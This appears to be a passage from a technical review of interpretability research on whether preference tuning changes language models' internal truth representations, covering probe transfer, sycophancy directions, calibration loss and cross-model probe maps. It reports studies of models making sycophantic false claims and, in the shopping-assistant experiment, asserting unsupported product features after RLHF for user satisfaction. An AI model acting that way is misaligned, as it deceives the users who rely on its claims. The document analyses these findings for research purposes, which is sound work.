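To relate transfer to geometry, Ying and colleagues compared probe directions a and b with a modified cosine:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction and which variations occur together. If the activations varied equally and independently in all directions, the formula would give the ordinary cosine.

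Mahalanobis cosine similarity is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. For probes a and b, aᵀΣb is the covariance between their scores, and aᵀΣa and bᵀΣb are the variances.

For example, suppose activations have two independent components with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The probes rank most examples similarly because the second component varies too little to have much effect on the scores. Yet their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10, or −0.8. The Mahalanobis cosine, which accounts for the difference in variance, is (1 − 0.09) / (1 + 0.09), or about 0.83.

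Real activations have the same problem on a larger scale. The activations in this experiment had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so ordinary cosine mostly compared weights that hardly affected the probes' outputs. It was near zero for most pairs of probes, including some that transferred almost perfectly. Across all pairs of datasets, Mahalanobis similarity predicted transfer AUC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine.

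This near-perfect fit is not very surprising, because one probe in each pair was trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so its scores closely follow the labels. Another probe's correlation with those scores is therefore close to its correlation with the labels, which is much the same as what AUC measures. The similarity between probes explains why transfer succeeds or fails, but it is not independent evidence that the model changed.

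### From base model to chat model

Ying and colleagues repeated the transfer test on three Llama models and their base versions, using probes trained on ordinary truths, apparently without the ethical judgements. On sycophantic lies, the probes had an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. By the earlier formula for normally distributed scores, an AUC of 0.74 corresponds to a separation of 0.91 standard deviations. The separation is 0.43 in the 70B chat model, about half as large, and 0.32 in the 8B chat model, about a third as large.

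Even in the base models, ordinary truth probes detected sycophantic lies poorly, so post-training widened an existing gap. In the toy example, the base model's kept and abandoned answers would also differ somewhat in the first number, and tuning would shrink this difference.

Each probe was trained and tested within one model, so the experiment measures how two directions relate, not whether a base model's probe works on the chat model. It can't show which direction moved. Du and colleagues found that truth directions for plain statements stay stable through tuning, which suggests the representation of sycophantic answers moved instead.

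The replication on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B was weaker. The gap between the base and chat versions appeared only when Ying and colleagues raised the probes' regularisation, a penalty on large weights, from 0.0001 to 1. A stronger penalty pulls a logistic regression towards the difference of means, so the two settings can give different directions for the same activations. The Llama comparison summarises the full results for all the models, which also use the stronger setting. With that setting, base models did better than chat models across the layers, so the choice of layer does not explain the gap.

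### Whether both models faced the same answers

Ying and colleagues state that the model generated the sycophantic and honest answers itself. They do not specify, in the main text or the appendix, whether the base models generated their own answers or processed those of the chat models.

If each model produced its own falsehoods, the AUCs of 0.74 and 0.62 come from different questions and answers. Llama-70B gave in to users mostly on questions where it was unsure, and its base version may have been unsure about other questions. Truth probes could do better on those other questions even if tuning had not changed the geometry.

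If both models read the chat model's answers, the labels recorded whether the chat model had abandoned its own answer, not anything the base model had done. In the version restricted to correct first answers, every sycophantic lie is also a wrong answer, so the base model's higher score could reflect ordinary recognition of errors.

Running both models on both sets of answers would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the answers. If the truth probes still did better in the base model on each set, the difference would have to come from the weights. Comparing the base model with the preference-tuned one also doesn't isolate the effect of the preference stage.

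### A changed belief or a separate signal

An AUC near 0.5 doesn't show whether the truth probe scores kept and abandoned answers high or low. If it scores both as clearly true, the model may have accepted the expert's answer. If both scores fall near the middle, the model may be representing something else that the probe doesn't measure. Ying and colleagues do not report the average scores that would distinguish these cases. The first case is plausible because Slocum and colleagues' system prompts could flip a truth probe's classification without changing any weights.

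Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much sycophancy is ordinary updating on new information taken too far. They gave four recent GPT and Claude models a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied its source. The models followed credible outside sources more often than they followed the user. The user's claim shifted answers about as much when only a private grader would see the reply as when the user would. This is a weak test of whether the models were trying to please the user, because the researchers told them in both cases that only factual correctness affected their score.

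Shapira and colleagues found that removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in smaller open models also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. If the two behaviours share a mechanism, some of the "lies" that Ying and colleagues report may be updates on expert testimony, since all the users in their study claim relevant credentials. Tuning could then have made a model rely more on users' claims without changing any stored fact. But Shapira and colleagues did not compare their models with the base versions.

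Other experiments support a separate signal. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found different directions for sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the other. Ying and colleagues' pairs contrast nearly the same two kinds of agreement, because the honest answer also agrees with the user.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to follow the user's opinion through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A few attention heads around layer 12 passed on the opinion, and heads from layer 17 onwards retrieved the answer. The tests used only questions on which the opinion had made the model switch to a wrong answer, so the share of sycophantic answers started at 100%. Replacing the outputs of four opinion heads with their outputs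 from a run without the opinion cut that share to 13.5%.

They then repeated the analysis on the base model. The later heads had almost identical effects in both models, averaging 0.117 and 0.118 for the ten strongest. The ten strongest opinion heads averaged 0.116 in the Instruct model but 0.051 in the base model. Some of this difference comes from choosing the heads that were strongest after tuning. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the Instruct model. The Instruct model also received a chat template that the base model did not, which may account for part of the increase.

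This is causal evidence that tuning left the retrieval of answers almost unchanged while making the model more sensitive to a stated opinion, which fits a wrapper better than a change in knowledge. But the opinion in the base comparison was just "The answer is (B)", with no mention of a user, so the heads may carry claims from any source, as Shapira and colleagues' account would predict. The experiment also traces only which answer the model retrieves, not whether it represents that answer as false.

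Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models represent a user's error internally even when they agree with it. In twelve open models, many of the attention heads that responded most to a user's false opinion also responded most to isolated false statements. Probes trained on sycophancy detected ordinary false statements with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth, well above what Ying and colleagues found in most cases.

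The two studies measured different things. Pandey compared prompts containing wrong and correct opinions just before the model replied, whether or not it then gave way, so his probes could detect that the user was wrong even when the model went on to resist. Ying and colleagues tested the replies themselves and used only cases where the model had given way. A model might represent a claim as false while reading it but no longer do so while asserting it. Shared attention heads can also write in different directions, so the overlap in heads that Pandey found is compatible with the limited overlap between sycophancy and truth directions reported in earlier work such as *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026).

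### Steering along the general direction

Ying and colleagues also tested whether Llama-8B uses the directions they found. They gave it 1,024 factual questions and measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along most of the specific directions widened this difference, by an average of 0.05, while steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the correct answer would become about 10.5 to 1 in the first case and 9.3 to 1 in the second. Steering along the direction specific to sycophancy narrowed the difference more than steering along the general one did.

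The effects are tiny, but they weaken the case for treating the general direction as a measure of belief. If the model used this direction to assess truth, steering it along the direction towards truth should improve its answers. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual information with information about sycophancy, and that such directions may suit monitoring better than steering. This would also explain why Du and colleagues could reverse a model's true-or-false judgements with a direction learned only from plain statements. Their task was easier to influence because the model only had to judge a finished statement.

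The general direction may still have a causal role. It lowered the score consistently, and with interventions this small, reversing the sign would probably have raised it. Ying and colleagues do not report a comparison with a random direction of the same size. The questions contained no user opinions, so the experiment does not test whether any of these directions makes a model defer to them. Testing that would require steering the model on the sycophancy questions, ideally in both its base and chat versions.

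### Whether the new geometry explains sycophancy

Ying and colleagues suggest that the wider gap in chat models may help explain why they are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence is a correlation, and they cite earlier papers for the difference in behaviour without reporting how often their own base models deferred to users. Their main chat model rarely did so, although its truth probes transferred poorly to sycophantic lies. Learning to defer to users could also cause the gap, if the model develops a separate signal for doing so.

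Pandey's training experiments show that preference training can make a model less sycophantic while largely preserving the geometric relation between its sycophancy and false-statement directions. Pandey used DPO to train two chat models on 1,000 preference pairs each. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, while transfer between the sycophancy and false-statement probes changed by less than 0.026 in AUC. Training on neutral pairs also left transfer almost unchanged. Unlike most base-to-chat comparisons, these experiments isolate the effect of preference training.

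This result doesn't rule out Ying and colleagues' explanation, because the DPO runs were short, used LoRA and started from models that had already been through post-training. Reducing sycophancy in a chat model also may not reverse whatever first produced it. But Pandey found a similar result when sycophancy increased. Sycophancy was 3.6 times as common in Zephyr, a DPO-trained descendant of Mistral-7B, while the correlation between the heads' importance for sycophancy and for false statements stayed at about 0.85. A stronger response to users' opinions, as in Chen and colleagues' comparison, could produce more sycophancy without moving the truth direction.

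## Confidence and claims before and after preference training

Researchers can also try to read a model's beliefs from its output probabilities. They can check, for example, how often the answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are right, which doesn't require looking at any activations. Preference training acts directly on these probabilities and can change them a lot. But the probabilities also determine how the model responds, so a change in them may reflect a new belief or only a new way of responding.

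### What calibration measures

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its probabilities imply. Suppose a base model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 50 of them it gives its answer a probability of 0.6 and gets 30 right, and on the other 50 it gives 0.9 and gets 45 right. The probabilities match the results in both groups. A tuned version picks the same answers, so it gets the same number right, but it gives them probabilities of 0.69 and 0.99. It is overconfident by about nine percentage points in each group.

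The usual measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups by probability and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where group b holds n_b of the N answers and confidence_b is their average probability. The base model's ECE is 0 and the tuned version's is 0.09.

In this example, tuning has doubled the log odds of every answer. Dividing the model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, by a number T called the temperature can undo that. A T of 2 turns 0.69 and 0.99 back into 0.6 and 0.9. Changing the temperature never changes which answer has the highest probability. If a single temperature restores a tuned model's calibration, the model must still be more confident on the questions it is more likely to get right, and tuning has changed only the scale of its confidence.

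### How far one temperature repairs a tuned model

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described worse calibration in GPT-4 after RLHF, and Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, credit it with the observation that preference training harms calibration. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already run what they called a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked very miscalibrated at first, but using a temperature of 2.5 for every test largely fixed the problem. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could repair.

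The exact solution of the RLHF objective, which reweights the SFT model's answers by their reward, shows when a temperature should restore the SFT model's probabilities. If the reward rises with the SFT model's own log probability, so that r = c · log π₀, then the tuned distribution π is proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 + c/β, and a temperature of 1 + c/β restores π₀. If the reward instead favours answers for some other reason, such as agreement with the user, it changes their order, and no single temperature can undo that.

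Xiao and colleagues fitted temperatures for four tuned models on a mixture of general, medical and science questions. They then measured the ECE on held-out questions from the same mixture and on a separate science test, ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Same mixture: no adjustment | One temperature | ARC-Challenge: no adjustment | One temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Tülu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
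| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |

The temperature removed 42% to 60% of the error on the original mixture, but only 12% of OLMo's error on ARC-Challenge. A change of scale therefore explains part of the loss of calibration, and the rest varies between models and tasks. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. They predicted a separate temperature for each token and improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods.

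Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of preference-tuned models to preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly than human raters do. If 70% of raters prefer one reply, for example, a collapsed model might give it 95% of the probability. The researchers argue that the collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model strongly favours one letter whether or not it is correct. The overconfidence was easy to reverse. Further fine-tuning on 3,000 questions cut the calibration error on the mixture to between 0.024 and 0.065 without lowering accuracy.

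Xiao and colleagues chose these four models for their poor calibration, so the problem may be less general than it looks. They found that Meta's own version of Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated. They also describe Vicuna as RLHF-trained, but its developers tuned it on user conversations, so its overconfidence may come from supervised fine-tuning.

Adjusting the temperature also has little effect on the words a model uses to express confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that even at the maximum temperature, models preferred phrases that strengthen a claim to phrases that weaken it. One public reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03 and hedged answers −1.86. With β at 1, this gap would multiply the odds of a plain answer over a hedged one by about 360. The exact factor means little because the scale of a reward is arbitrary, but such a reward can train a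 model to drop its hedges without increasing its confidence in the facts.

### Base and tuned models on the same questions

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, the set of exam questions Ying and colleagues also used. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its own chat template, which separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the format.

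| Model | ECE: base | ECE: tuned, plain prompt | ECE: tuned, chat template | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
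| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. On the plain prompt, tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.131, and the chat template added another 0.027, so most of the increase came from the change in weights. In each family, calibration worsened less in the larger model than in the smaller one.

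Gemma 3 4B's ECE in chat format is close to the worst its accuracy allows. A model certain of every answer and right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 0.42. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe calculating the error over all four options, which would give about 0.21 for such a model, but their figures fit an error calculated on the chosen answer alone.) Probabilities that are nearly always 1 are almost useless for judging which answers to trust, although the logits behind them may still differ from question to question.

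The comparison covers only base models and finished chat models, so it cannot show whether the preference stage caused the loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues, who name instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes, and Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models favoured confident replies whether or not they were correct. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) cites Nakkiran and colleagues for a similar loss after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adds that reasoning step by step before answering also harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, which rewards developers for training models to guess.

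### The same answer from the user or the model

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed that a tuned model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed the same answer either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true", a percentage written by the model, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". When the answer appeared as the model's own, average confidence rose by 16, 18 and 27 percentage points respectively.

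Both conditions used the same weights and factual content, so a stored belief about the answer cannot explain the difference. The model's stated confidence must include something like a commitment to its earlier reply. The effect ranged from 1.5 to 11 points in Llama 3.1 70B and from 7 to 46 points in Qwen3 30B. Moving an answer to the user's message improved calibration, but the tuned models generally remained worse calibrated than their base models.

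Asking a model whether an answer is true is a common way to measure its belief, but it can fail badly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B about all four options for each question, three of which are wrong. The ECE was 0.02 for the base model and 0.65 for the tuned model with the chat template. If the errors are all overconfidence, the tuned model gave "true" an average probability of about 0.9, so it endorsed most of the wrong options too. It still chose the right option more often than the base model did, so it had not lost the ability to tell the options apart.

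### Entropy neurons

If tuning mainly rescales confidence, it might do so through neurons that already serve this purpose. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons in the last MLP layer. These neurons have large output weights but write in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. They affect the output indirectly, because the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before converting it to logits. Adding a large value in one of these directions therefore shrinks everything else.

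In a toy network, the final activation is (2, 1, 0). The network divides it by its length, then multiplies the first number by five to get the logit for answer A and the second by five to get the logit for answer B. The third number affects the logits only through the length. The logits differ by 2.24, which gives A a probability of 0.90. If an entropy neuron changes the third number to 4, the length grows from 2.24 to 4.58, the difference between the logits shrinks to 1.09, and the probability of A falls to 0.75. A is still the preferred answer, and the effect on the probabilities is the same as using a temperature of about 2.

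Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this route by fixing each neuron at its average activation, both with the normalisation allowed to change in response and with it held constant. Holding it constant made little difference for randomly chosen neurons, but the change in normalisation accounted for much of the effect of entropy neurons. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B.

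Du and colleagues then compared entropy neurons before and after tuning. To select them, they took the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights in each model's last MLP layer and picked the ten whose direct effect varied least across the vocabulary. The Llama-3.1-8B base model shared all ten with its SFT version and eight with its Instruct version. The Mistral base model shared eight with its SFT version and nine with its Instruct version, and Llama 2 7B shared nine with its chat version. The shared neurons also had nearly the same weights. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the change in confidence.

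The data support only the claim that the neurons survived. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its output weights, and Du and colleagues compared the weights. In the toy network, an activation that falls from 4 to 0 raises the probability of A from 0.75 to 0.90 without any change to the neuron's weights. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 with DPO, the toxic neurons kept their output weights but activated less. The overlap would also be more informative with a baseline, since most groups of neurons might look stable in models whose weights have barely changed. A direct test would copy the entropy neurons' activations from the base model into the tuned one on the same questions and measure whether the ECE falls.

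### Rewarding satisfied shoppers

Overconfidence doesn't by itself make a model's claims less true. OpenAI reported that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but much better after RLHF. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a case where RLHF made a model's claims less truthful. It takes the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth.

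Liang and colleagues put the model in the role of a shopping assistant. The customer sees three products and their prices and asks which ones have a particular feature. The model also has a private list of each product's attributes. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, with the requested feature listed as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. A second language model then classified the assistant's reply as claiming that the feature was present, that it was absent, or that this was uncertain.

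One study tested Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In one scenario, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, and the list of three microwaves did not specify whether the cheapest had one. Before RLHF, the assistant told the customer that this information was missing. Afterwards, it claimed that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest. The table gives the share of replies that claimed the feature was present.

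| Feature on the private list | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Liang and colleagues measure the association between the list and the claims with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It fell from 0.575 to 0.269, which matches the Llama-3 results. The same calculation for Llama-2 gives a fall from about 0.43 to 0.21.

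The paper describes the trained model as largely indifferent to the truth, but its claims still depended on the list. After training, Llama-3 denied having the feature in 25.8% of cases where it was absent and 1.2% where it was present. Cramér's V drops both when a model distinguishes the cases less well and when it becomes more likely to answer yes. Signal detection can separate these two effects. Comparing claims about present and absent features gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3 before RLHF and 1.5 after it for Llama-3, and about 1.6 and 1.0 for Llama-2, a fall of about a third in both models. The larger change was a strong new bias towards claiming that the feature was present.

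Some of this bias may come from the classifier. Several of the published post-RLHF replies use phrases such as "likely to have", which a classifier could label as either a positive claim or an uncertain one.

### The Bullshit Index

To compare the model's claims with its beliefs, Liang and colleagues asked it separately whether the product had the feature. It had to answer 1 for yes or 2 for no, and they took the probability of the first token as its belief p. With y equal to 1 if the reply claimed the feature was present and 0 if it claimed the feature was absent, their index is

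BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ · √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief behind positive claims, μ₀ is the average belief behind negative claims, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and q is the share of positive claims. An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means the two are unrelated. A model that always claims the opposite of its belief would also score near 0, because the formula does not depend on the sign of r.

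The example below has four products and three ways of making claims about them.

| Belief that the feature is present | Honest claims | Eager claims | Unrelated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.1 | No | No | Yes |
| Correlation r | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Bullshit Index | 0.05 | 0.27 | 1 |

For the honest claims, the average beliefs are 0.8 and 0.2, σ is 0.316 and q is 0.5, so r is (0.6 / 0.316) · 0.5, or 0.95. The eager model has the same beliefs, and it too never claims one feature while denying another to which it assigns a higher probability. It differs only in its lower threshold for saying yes, which raises its index by 0.22.

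In the shopping experiment, RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). A rise of that size could come mostly from a lower threshold, which fits the bias in the claims. The rise is good evidence that the model's claims matched its measured beliefs less closely after RLHF, but weaker evidence that the model stopped using its beliefs.

The index also depends on calibration. If training doubles the log odds of all four beliefs, as in the first example in this section, the eager model's index rises from 0.27 to 0.33 even though its claims and the order of its beliefs have not changed. Comparing ranks would avoid this problem.

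Liang and colleagues also applied the index to a second set of scenarios, where GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987. These scores are hard to interpret because the prompt stated a drawback in every scenario, so a well-informed model would believe nearly all of the drawbacks were real. When beliefs hardly vary, they can't correlate strongly with anything. The published correlations of −0.48 and −0.13 would also have to be ten times smaller to match these scores.

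### Informed but not reporting

Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF left the model informed about the truth but "uncommitted to reporting it". Their main evidence is that RLHF increased positive claims most when the measured belief was low. One would expect this if only the reporting had changed.

A comparison at each level of belief doesn't show whether training moved cases from one level to another. Suppose RLHF raised the model's belief in absent features from 0.1 to 0.4. The model would be less well informed, and it could still make more false claims at every level. The clearest check would be to compare how well the measured beliefs separate present from absent features before and after RLHF, using AUC, which Liang and colleagues don't report. Cases where the list doesn't specify the feature are less useful here, because the honest answer is "unknown" and the belief question only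 allows yes or no.

Liang and colleagues call their starting model a "base LLM", but it had almost certainly been through chat tuning already. Its sample replies open with phrases such as "I'd be happy to help you with that", and it follows the shopping instructions well. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the added RLHF better than a comparison with a pretrained model would. However, it cannot show what a model's first preference training does, and Meta's chat version of Llama 2 had already been through RLHF.

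A multiple-choice answer also comes from the tuned weights, so it may be another assertion rather than a belief. If the model answers the belief question after replying to the customer, it may give an answer that supports its earlier claim, as in the ownership experiment. Beliefs and claims would then agree more, which would tend to hide the gap that Liang and colleagues found. That gap shows that the model can give different answers about the same product depending on the question, which is evidence that RLHF did not erase all the information from the list.

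The list was in the prompt, though, so the model could answer without stored knowledge. Retaining the ability to look up an attribute is much weaker preservation than retaining a belief about the world that training has repeatedly contradicted.

Probes could test the explanation without relying on what the model says. Researchers could fit a probe on the starting model to detect whether the list describes a feature as present or absent, then apply it to the trained model after it has read the list and again while it makes a false claim. Testing during the false claim matters because truth probes that work well on plain statements can do poorly on sycophantic replies. A refitted probe and steering would help interpret the result, as in the earlier test for separating belief from assertion.

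## What a transferred probe does and does not show

A base model's probe working on the tuned model does not prove that the representation survived tuning, or that the belief did. A probe can transfer even between models that share no weights, and it may detect wording instead of truth. A model may also carry a truth signal without relying on it when it makes a claim.

### Carrying probes between unrelated models

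Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, carried probes between 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Unrelated models use different coordinates, so the researchers first fitted a translation for each pair. They ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict the target model's activations from the source model's. The resulting map turns a source activation x into

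M(x) = (x − μ_source) W + μ_target

where each μ is a model's average activation and W is the fitted matrix.

One of their probes scores answers to multiple-choice questions. For each of 50 labelled questions, they took the activation for the correct answer minus the average for the wrong ones, then averaged these differences. Another probe separates positive from negative film reviews. They measured success by recovery:

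R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

Here E_carried is the accuracy of the carried probe, and E_own is the accuracy of a probe built in the target model. For questions, E₀ is the accuracy of picking the answer to which the target model assigns the highest probability. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, E₀ on TruthfulQA was 34% and the model's own probe reached 78%, so a carried probe with 76% accuracy would have a recovery of 95%.

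A map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions recovered 77% of the gain on TruthfulQA but only 16% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Adding unlabelled answers from the same tests to the fitting data raised these figures to 98% and 88%. When the fitting data included unlabelled reviews, the transferred sentiment probe was 89.6% accurate, compared with 89.5% for the target models' own probes.

Armstrong and colleagues also included four base models, in a single run. The table gives the average recovery with the extra text in the map.

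| Probe carried from | Probe carried to | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its own Instruct version | 80% | 99% | 101% |
| Base model | Another model's Instruct version | 88% | 97% | 93% |
| Instruct model | Its own base version | 92% | 101% | 97% |
| Instruct model | Another model's base version | 68% | 101% | 93% |
| Base model | Another base model | 61% | 100% | 97% |

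Recovery between base and tuned models was 93% to 101% on TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 68% to 92% on ARC. The lowest ARC figure, 61%, comes from pairs of base models. Shared ancestry made little difference on TruthfulQA. On ARC, a base model's probe did slightly worse on its own Instruct version than on other models' Instruct versions. Shared ancestry did seem to help on ARC when the probe was transferred from an Instruct model to its own base model, but the 92% recovery there comes from only two pairs.

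### Why a fitted map is weak evidence of preservation

If a probe carries over through a fitted map to unrelated models about as well as to the base model's own descendant, its success on the descendant can't show that tuning left the representation unchanged. The map removes the differences that the comparison should detect. In the earlier worked example, tuning rotated every activation by ninety degrees, which lowered the base probe's AUC to 0.5. A map fitted on unlabelled activations would turn (a, b) into (−b, a). It would therefore turn the base direction (4, 2) into (−2, 4), the direction of a probe fitted on the rotated model, and the AUC would return to 1.

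The carried probe will also be close to the target's own probe if the map predicts the target's activations well. Each probe is a difference between class averages, and an accurate map produces averages close to the target's own. The source model has in effect supplied the labels for a new probe. Success then shows that the target model separates the classes linearly, which researchers could learn by fitting a probe directly to its activations.

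Random directions carried through a map classified sentiment with 47.5% accuracy, about the level of guessing, so not every direction transfers. Different models also seem to learn representations that a linear map can roughly translate. Similarity between a base and a tuned model may therefore partly reflect what both learned from similar text, which is another reason for caution in drawing conclusions about tuning.

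A mapped probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to either model. Ridge regression keeps a share s / (s + λ) of a direction, where s measures how much the map's training activations vary along it and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, it keeps 90% of a direction with s = 9 but only 20% of one with s = 0.25. Activations on mathematics problems barely varied along the relevant directions, and a map fitted only on them recovered 15% on TruthfulQA. The general map did poorly on ARC because the probe is applied to questions followed by candidate answers, and the map's training data included 600 ARC questions without the answers.

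A probe that transfers without a map is much stronger evidence, because it works only if the two models at least roughly share coordinates. A direction unrelated to the target model's coordinates would fail, as Armstrong and colleagues' random directions did, with 52% accuracy on sentiment. Du and colleagues' truth probe for the base Llama model worked on the Instruct model without refitting, which supports the claim that something along that direction survived tuning.

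### Whether the probe detects truth or wording

The surviving signal may only reflect the wording of the statements, and tuning probably changes little about how the model encodes wording. *How High Is 0.6?* proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score of a classifier given only simple features of the input. For truth probes, these features are short sequences of characters and words. As in Mallen and colleagues' experiment, the adjusted score U is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe covers. Here the ceiling is 1.

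The floor is close to chance within most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but it reaches 0.97 to 0.99 on their number comparisons. A statement that begins with a large number followed by "is larger than" is usually true, so a classifier can do well without comparing the two numbers. A probe trained and tested on these statements can be almost perfectly accurate and still reveal very little about truth.

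Testing a probe on a different dataset is a good way to answer the objection that it detects only wording. A wording classifier trained on the number comparisons scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, while Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97. That gives a U of (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94. When the training data were statements about cities and their negations, and the test data were negated translations, the wording classifier scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99. Comparison with a wording classifier gives less support to published probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which scored 0.94 to 0.98 when wording alone reached 0.92 to 0.98.

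Du and colleagues always tested their truth probes on a topic left out of the training data, so simple wording cues probably explain little of their result. A text-only baseline on the same splits would confirm this, as Tsatsos's did for part of the signal in harmful requests.

Even a probe that scores above the floor can depend on something other than truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, with an AUC near 0. A probe would behave this way if it detected whether the city and country belong together. That signal would be strong for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France",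 although only the first is true.

The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 12, two directions each explained about a third of the variance related to truth, and only one of them reverses under negation. Du and colleagues also took their Llama probes from layer 12 and tested transfer on plain facts, so part of what transferred may be the association between a subject and an object. Adding negated statements to the test would separate this association from truth.

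### Other tasks, prompts and kinds of text

Tuning can also preserve a representation of truth for one kind of question but not for another. In the same study, probes trained on simple facts did poorly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on similar statements about only two cities scored 0.57 on the longer lists, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations therefore held some information about whether the count was right, but along a different direction. A probe trained on plain facts in the base model would not show whether tuning preserved that information.

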